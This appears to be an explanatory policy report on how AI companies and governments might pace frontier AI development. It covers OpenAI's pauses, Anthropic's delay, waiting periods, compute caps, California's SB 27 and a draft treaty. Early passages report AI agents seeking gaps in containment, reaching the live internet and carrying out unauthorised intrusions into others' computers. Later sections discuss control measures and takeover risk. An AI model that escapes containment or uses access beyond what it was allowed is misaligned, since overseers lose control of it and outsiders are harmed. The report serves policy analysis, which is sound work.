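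OpenAI decided to resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Engineers could meet both conditions within days, so the pause was unlikely to last long. Neither condition required OpenAI to show that the model would stop looking for gaps.

Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had by then barred live internet access from frontier training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's strongest models now test the containment continually, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

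On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced that they had discovered several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. If the flaws already existed on 1 October, OpenAI had missed them before it resumed training. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported the announcement in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. It also reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. The company had been reviewing its models' past behaviour since the Hugging Face incident, and the number suggests that there were many other incidents, though some may have been trivial.

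### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights before starting.

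Amodei said that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred caused the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

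The delay applied to one pretraining run. Research continued, and chips set aside for pretraining can do other work in the meantime, such as training existing models further or serving customers. Partly for this reason, Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low.

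Outsiders also have trouble telling a deliberate delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. The question is reasonable because Anthropic had released new models that same month and outsiders do not know when the next run would otherwise have started. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that the delay came with other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety work.

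Embedded evaluators could answer the question by looking at the original schedule and at how the company used the chips. They could also check in January whether security and alignment had improved enough to meet the new standard. Anthropic chose that standard and can change it, so an outside opinion would be useful before the run begins.

### Evaluators, dismissals and shared limits

Companies have made the most progress on the first of Amodei's three steps. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, and METR's eleven weeks there produced a public estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Anthropic's redactions showed that evaluators' access still has limits. Amodei says that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, advocates steps similar to his for the whole industry.

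On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, one of OpenAI's evaluators, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job.

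OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company does need some rules, since someone could reach its model weights through an evaluator's laptop. But evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell them less. In a letter, the three researchers warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, giving evaluators access to the company's offices is of limited use. Agreeing in advance on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both sides better than a dispute afterward.

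The second step has produced proposals but no agreement among the companies. On the day Anthropic disclosed its delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

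OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and tends to fall smoothly as pretraining grows. However, it may miss much of what a model learns after pretraining, such as Kimi's hacking skills, because learning to hack need not make a model much better at predicting ordinary text. Developers would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

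OpenAI has suggested that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it has not proposed where that limit should be. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also has not said who would check compliance or what the penalty for breaking the rules would be. A rival could therefore endorse the idea without changing any of its plans.

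On the third step, the White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not slow AI development. Lifland doubts that the first two steps can achieve much without the third. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would rather pause AI research now and use the time to negotiate with Beijing.

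### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade. In a typical case, several manufacturers agree to produce less so they can all charge more. An agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly could look similar to a court. Customers would pay the same monthly fee for a weaker product than competition would have given them, and the companies would save money on research.

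AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would risk breaking antitrust law, and their good motives would be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court would not accept an argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

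A company can legally slow down on its own, even if its rivals separately decide to do the same. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay were therefore much safer legally than a joint pause would have been. Companies can also usually lobby together for a law that slows all of them. They risk breaking the law if they agree among themselves to slow down, and a court can infer such an agreement from their behaviour even if nobody signed anything.

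By 21 September, nine days after the essay, someone had filed such a case. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying customers. The endorsements on 12 September are obvious evidence, but by themselves they look rather weak. The four men agreed on a direction without naming a date, a rate of progress or a model to hold back, and OpenAI's one specific promise was about evaluators. The subscribers would also have to show a loss. Even a weak case can make companies cautious, because plaintiffs who win a private antitrust suit can recover three times their losses.

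In the essay, Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without legal trouble. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. A waiver this narrow might let the companies compare test results or draft a common standard, but it might not cover an agreement to train more slowly, which the second step would eventually need. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will require more government support.

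An American waiver would also leave the companies at legal risk in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and its guidance on agreements between competitors offers a partial safe harbour only for sustainability standards, Constantin reports. A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with their rivals.

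### Are the pledges an attempt at regulatory capture?

On the night of the pledges, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. Sacks and other critics in Silicon Valley also argued that slowing down would help China catch up.

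There are good reasons for suspicion. Large companies can afford lawyers, safety teams and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so expensive rules can protect them from new competitors. The timing was also convenient, since the midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Sanders had just proposed to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

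But the companies did give something up. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it wanted to sell, then paused most work on its strongest models for 11 days. It also took on large continuing expenses for monitoring, and later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed a major training run by at least six weeks. This partly meets Sacks's challenge, since both companies acted before any law required them to.

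These sacrifices are not equally strong evidence against the charge. OpenAI paused after its own systems had failed, and it had strong legal and commercial reasons to stop agents that were breaking into other people's computers. It is hard to know how much safety influenced OpenAI's decision to stay private, because companies put off listings for many reasons. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. Anthropic's training delay is better evidence of a willingness to give something up for safety, because no accident forced it, but it is also the hardest of these sacrifices for outsiders to check.

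The laws Amodei asks for are better evidence than the pauses of whether Anthropic is trying to capture its regulator. A company with that aim would probably want a federal law that replaced stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not think complying with AI regulation should shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. Amodei's main requirements would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up well behind them would not need to host a team of evaluators.

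The charge fits the antitrust waiver better. The waiver would let the leading companies discuss matters that affect how fast they compete, and a rival outside the talks would have to trust that they discussed only safety. Requiring the companies to publish minutes or have a government lawyer present would make the waiver much harder to abuse.

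## Limits on using AI to build more capable AI

Engineers at AI companies now have models write training code, run experiments and judge the results. A better model speeds up this work, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October, mostly for this reason.

Suppose that each new model takes six months to build at today's pace, and that each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it did. The next four models would then take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, for a total of about 14.4 months instead of 24. Real progress will be less regular, because good ideas get harder to find and a large training run takes weeks regardless of the researchers' skill. But if each model keeps speeding up work on the next, people will have the least time to check the most capable models.

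Delaying one training run does little to limit the use of AI to build more capable AI if a company's existing models keep doing research in the meantime. Several recent proposals therefore restrict which models may do research, how much compute research may use, when a company may move on to the next model, or how capable the resulting models may become.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

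On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement.
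- The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

Lifland also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use of a model if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and argues for slowing it. He expects decisions about what to block to involve contested judgment calls, but supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

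The newest proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build more capable AI. Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently or to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or able to follow the work. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. A law needs a line between the two ends, and Casar's call to "Ban RSI" did not include one. Amodei would draw it with a waiting period. For a fixed time after training a new model, a company could not use it to make later models more capable.

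To pace AI development more generally, he prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Waiting periods

Amodei suggests starting with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Gould and Bostock note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that he compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on each of its models that advances the frontier.

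A waiting period is easy to verify and doesn't require a judgment about how dangerous a model is. But someone has to decide which models are a big enough advance to trigger it, and which work counts as improving future models. In Anthropic's trial, Anthropic decides both. A company that wanted to evade the rule could upgrade its model in many small steps and treat none as significant. It could also label the work as safety research, since making a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful, or let a start-up do the research with the new model and then buy the results.

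An evaluator could check compliance by comparing records of which model worked on each internal research task with the date that model's training ended. It would be harder to catch an engineer who used a personal account to ask the public version of the same model about a training problem.

A 60-day wait delays each generation by less than 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model:

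delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the previous one. The formula holds as long as the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. With s = 1.5, as in the example above, a two-month wait adds two-thirds of a month of delay per generation. The first model arrives on time, and the fourth arrives after 16.4 months instead of 14.4. If a new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would add 1.8 months.

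### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland used it to estimate how much waiting periods would delay two milestones, and Gould and Bostock used it to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |
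| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

The later milestones are delayed more because the wait applies to more generations of models, and because a 60-day-old model falls further behind as progress speeds up.

Lifland's figure for Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is much smaller, at 2 to 3 days. The delay postpones only one training run, and researchers meanwhile keep looking for better methods with their best existing models. The postponed run can then use whatever they find. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six extra weeks of research get about 14% more out of the same chips. At the 27-fold rate in the earlier example of doubled progress, the gain is 46%. A 14-day wait is shorter than six weeks, but it slows the research behind every later model.

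All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. His estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both depend on the same model of how research speeds up. Forecasters' dates for the full automation of AI research also differ by more than these waiting periods would delay it.

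Even so, the estimates suggest that a waiting period of this length is unlikely to add the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would add about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he likens the 14-day rule to slowing to 85. Lifland is more favorable. He considers the delay non-negligible and thinks Anthropic will benefit from the practice. The trial may be most useful for finding out whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers.

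### Caps on the compute used for research

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the companies move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. The percentages below are invented examples.

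| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI research) by a year. They expect this would most likely still be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

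Cotra's simple model helps explain why a cap might delay progress more than a waiting period does. In her model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of the product of research labour and experiment compute. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If people did all the research, only experiment compute would shrink, and progress would slow by a factor of √4.4, or about 2.1. If AI did all the research, labour would shrink by a factor of 4.4 too, because AI researchers run on chips that count towards the cap, and progress would slow by the full factor of 4.4. A cap therefore slows progress more as companies automate their research.

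A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute triples every year, 15% of it will equal the amount the company used before the cap after about 16 months. A fixed limit would not loosen this way. One option the project has suggested is 10% of the compute a company has at the end of 2026.

To measure the share, a company would log every job on its chips and convert hours on different types of chip into a common unit, such as H100 hours. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by purpose. Any job that made models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also made them safer. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define this category precisely, and disputes over it seem inevitable.

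A company could evade the cap by renting compute that it leaves out of its logs, or by classifying capability research as something else. In their fuller version, Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that describes, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute classified as outside capability research were actually used for it, the chance that the sample would include no disguised project is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth were, the chance is about 55%. The sample also helps only if readers can recognise a disguised project from the company's description.

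Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error in companies' reported figures to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all their compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. They also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false reporting carries penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires.

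### Does less compute slow research?

The best direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the original papers' experiments. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a millionth of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Nine of the innovations took almost no compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed no full training run to test.

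Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result also weakens the case for using export controls to slow Chinese research, because Chinese developers probably have enough chips for most such experiments.

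His estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have used a great deal of compute, and most later work checking that an idea still helps in larger models. They also leave out methods that closed companies keep secret and everything after pretraining. The compute behind the more demanding innovations was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, a typical one would need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so a looser cap might then have more effect. But researchers short of compute would probably learn to use it more efficiently.

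A 15% cap would leave a frontier company with far more than eight chips, but Barnett's result doesn't rule out the year's delay that Larsen and Dean predict. He counted which discoveries would fit under a cap and did not estimate how long researchers would take to make them. A company with less compute could still test any one of the 36 ideas, but it could test fewer at once, with fewer AI researchers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that America's ninefold advantage over China in compute will increasingly give it faster research. This reasoning is plausible but still mostly theory. A frontier company could test it by cutting its research compute and publishing the effect.

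Researchers also disagree about whether capability research is the right place to take compute from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In his model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51%, and the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. If he is right, Larsen and Dean are wrong to give most of the freed compute to customers. But his result depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured well.

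### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would cap research compute and impose a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027, for developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. From July 2027, a state agency could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

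During the wait, a company could train and test a new model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security, but not to automate frontier research. The wait would run from the last change to the model's weights, so a company could not avoid it by claiming that training was still under way.

The AI Futures Project has advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and strongly supports it, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, find several holes:

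- The limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below that size may already do research better than a larger one that is several months old.
- Start-ups could do AI research with a large developer's newest model, and the results could find their way back to the developer.
- Each developer could choose how to measure its own compute.
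- Independent checks of the reported figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

They also fear that the bill will take effect too late. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by May 2027, a month after the limits would start, and the others expect it later that year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but writes that he would not have a year ago, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Congress might also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal law that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced the draft.

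State limits would not bind Chinese developers. But in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the Chinese companies would have less to steal.

### Halts until a safety case is accepted

Another approach ties the pace of development to evidence of safety. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and would halt development until it had answered their objections. The auditors would judge the company's argument instead of counting days or chips. A company could evade this requirement by choosing a lenient auditor or by avoiding the tests most likely to make its model misbehave.

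Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, explains why the AI Futures Project prefers to cap compute. His main worry is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to say yes, and dangerous work could continue with their approval. OpenAI's experience in September gives this some support, since its safety case assumed that a model could not reach the live internet, and one later did.

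He also thinks such halts would come too late. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than the driver expects. Thieves could also steal a company's research before it had a model it considered too dangerous to deploy. Rivals have much more reason to believe a company is serious if it slows down now, at a visible sacrifice, than if it promises to stop later. Waiting may also leave too little time to negotiate.

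A cap avoids several of these problems because it can start before anyone agrees on how to assess risk, and an auditor can check the percentage against a log. But it treats careful and reckless companies alike, and a company could comply without doing any alignment research. A halt until the developer makes a safety case would at least require it to show something about how its model behaves. The project would keep risk assessment, and Westover would use the time gained by a cap to develop it into a proper science.

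The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather stop companies from using risky new models internally than reallocate their compute. Lifland and Dean (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps on R&D compute are about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research. They think the two are close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is easier to pass.

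### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Unlike the other three designs, this one would apply even to a model with exactly the right values. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's reason, that a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People could not check its decisions or tell whether it was still serving them.

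OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most other training methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI published its models' scores on a sample of its internal source code, given as the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of around 37%.

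The measure improves on a compute threshold by capturing gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. But it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training had made the models far more capable. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining and put its effort into reinforcement learning.

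Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. A prediction that gives a passage a log probability of −100 scores 1.0 if the company splits the passage into 100 tokens, but 1.25 if it splits the passage into 80. Scoring per character would fix this. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because rivals cannot use OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and then they could train on it. An embedded evaluator could instead run a secret text through each company's model before the later stages of training.

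Perplexity also does not measure how a model compares with people, which is what the limit is supposed to address. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so whoever set a limit in advance would be guessing what a model just below it could do. OpenAI leaves the choice to society and wants the companies to agree on common rules, but an agreement among rivals to make their products less capable could raise the antitrust problem described earlier.

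### Where Anthropic and OpenAI differ

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would rather measure progress with tests of what models can do, but he complains that it has not named a specific test. Capability tests pick up what a model learns after pretraining, and they can target a particular danger, such as hacking. But they go out of date as models reach the top scores, and a developer can train for them. An evaluator cannot easily tell how much danger a small drop in perplexity represents. The two measures have different weaknesses, so a regulator would do better to require both.

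The companies also differ on when to slow down. Amodei's waiting period would apply after every significant advance, however safe the new model looked, and Anthropic is already trying a short version. OpenAI's limits would hold a company back only when it reached a threshold. Those limits could eventually be much stricter than the waiting period, because they could prohibit a system that had passed every safety test. How much they restrict would depend largely on who decides when to loosen them.

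## A draft treaty to stop the largest training runs

A cap on research compute in American law would bind only American companies. The most detailed plan for binding every country is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles that combine both kinds of restriction. The draft would ban large training runs and some research, register most of the world's AI chips, and refuse new chips to countries that don't join. The treaty would stay in force until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades.

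The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by the two countries alone might last a couple of years. The two governments would form an executive council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but could not easily sign such a treaty. It could accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

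### The limits on training

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval before starting, and below 10^22 anyone may train without it. The ban's limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The table shows how the draft would treat new runs the same size as some well-known past ones.

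| Training run | FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a Qwen model | 8 × 10^20 | Allowed |
| Each model in the experiment that filtered out dangerous biology | 2.3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | about 5 × 10^24 | Banned |
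| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Banned |

Scher and colleagues set the limit below models that already existed, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They call their numbers guesses that negotiators should revise.

To get approval, a developer would submit its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to sign off. The run could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model behaved worryingly.

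Some safety research would have to go through the same process. The biology experiment in the table, for example, would need signatures from both governments, although the technical body could exempt safety tests, medical technology and other work it considers safe. Companies would also worry about showing their methods to inspectors from a rival country, who would remember some of what they read even though the draft forbids them from taking data away.

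By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Governments cannot take those weights back, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. By the usual formula for training compute, someone could still train Llama 3.1 405B on another 41 billion tokens. That is less than 0.3% of its original training data, but about ten times as much as DeepSeek probably used to teach a Qwen model R1's reasoning. The limit would therefore rule out the largest further training runs but still allow substantial improvements.

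### Finding and registering the chips

Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared data centre. America's November rule on remote access lets a data centre provide about 47 times that much computing power to Chinese customers before its supplier needs a licence.

Owners would keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of chip locations, types and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. The government would also give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

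New chips would be the easier ones to track. Inspectors would start at the factories that make memory and processors, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly until they were running in a declared data centre. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both leading powers. The rule is stricter for machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after it had left the treaty.

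Chips already in use are harder to find. Governments would require owners to report them, then check the reports against several years of sales records. Smuggled chips would be missing from many of those records, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Satellites can pick out the largest data centres by their electrical substations and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody had turned one into a data centre.

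| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Planned time to register | Do satellites help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | First day | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | First day | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 days | Somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | 100 days | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year | No |

These times assume that each chip performs about 10^15 8-bit operations a second, roughly two and a half times the training speed used earlier in this report's examples. The plan is to register each cluster at about the time it could finish a banned run, except for the very largest sites. But the treaty text gives governments 120 days to register everything, while the detailed timetable gives them until the second year to register the smallest clusters. The timetable looks more realistic, since Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

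### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that the owners are only running existing models or doing approved training. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables between chips. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the owner's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military data centres could have less intrusive checks, but a rival would most want to see those sites.

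Some of these tools already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by how ready the technology is. The table lists some of the most relevant.

| No technical obstacle | Needs considerable work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Moving chips into declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
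| Inspecting and monitoring data centres | Inspecting chip factories | Limits on use built into chips |
| Verifying that a chip factory has shut down | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Software that controls what chips run |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Auditors based inside AI companies | Auditing by AI systems |

The grades do not cover political obstacles. For example, the Chinese government, rather than any technical problem, keeps American inspectors out of Chinese data centres. The "auditors" grade dates from 2025, and METR's weeks at Anthropic have since shown that at least a limited version of auditing is practical when a company cooperates.

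Better chips could eventually reduce the need for on-site inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips with built-in caps on computing or a licence that the owner has to renew. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a government's covert attempts to break them. Manufacturers would then need more time to build or refit the chips, so a treaty signed soon would have to depend mostly on people, cameras and cables.

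### Limits on research, and how to detect violations

Registering chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, the largest cluster that governments could safely leave unregistered shrinks from 16 chips to fewer than two in two years. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

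The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This includes research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. The technical body would decide which research is restricted. Borderline cases would be difficult. For example, a method that helps a medical model learn from less data might help a chatbot do the same.

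Chip inspections would miss much of this research. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and the draft lets anyone own twice that without registering it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help, many of which involve watching or questioning people.

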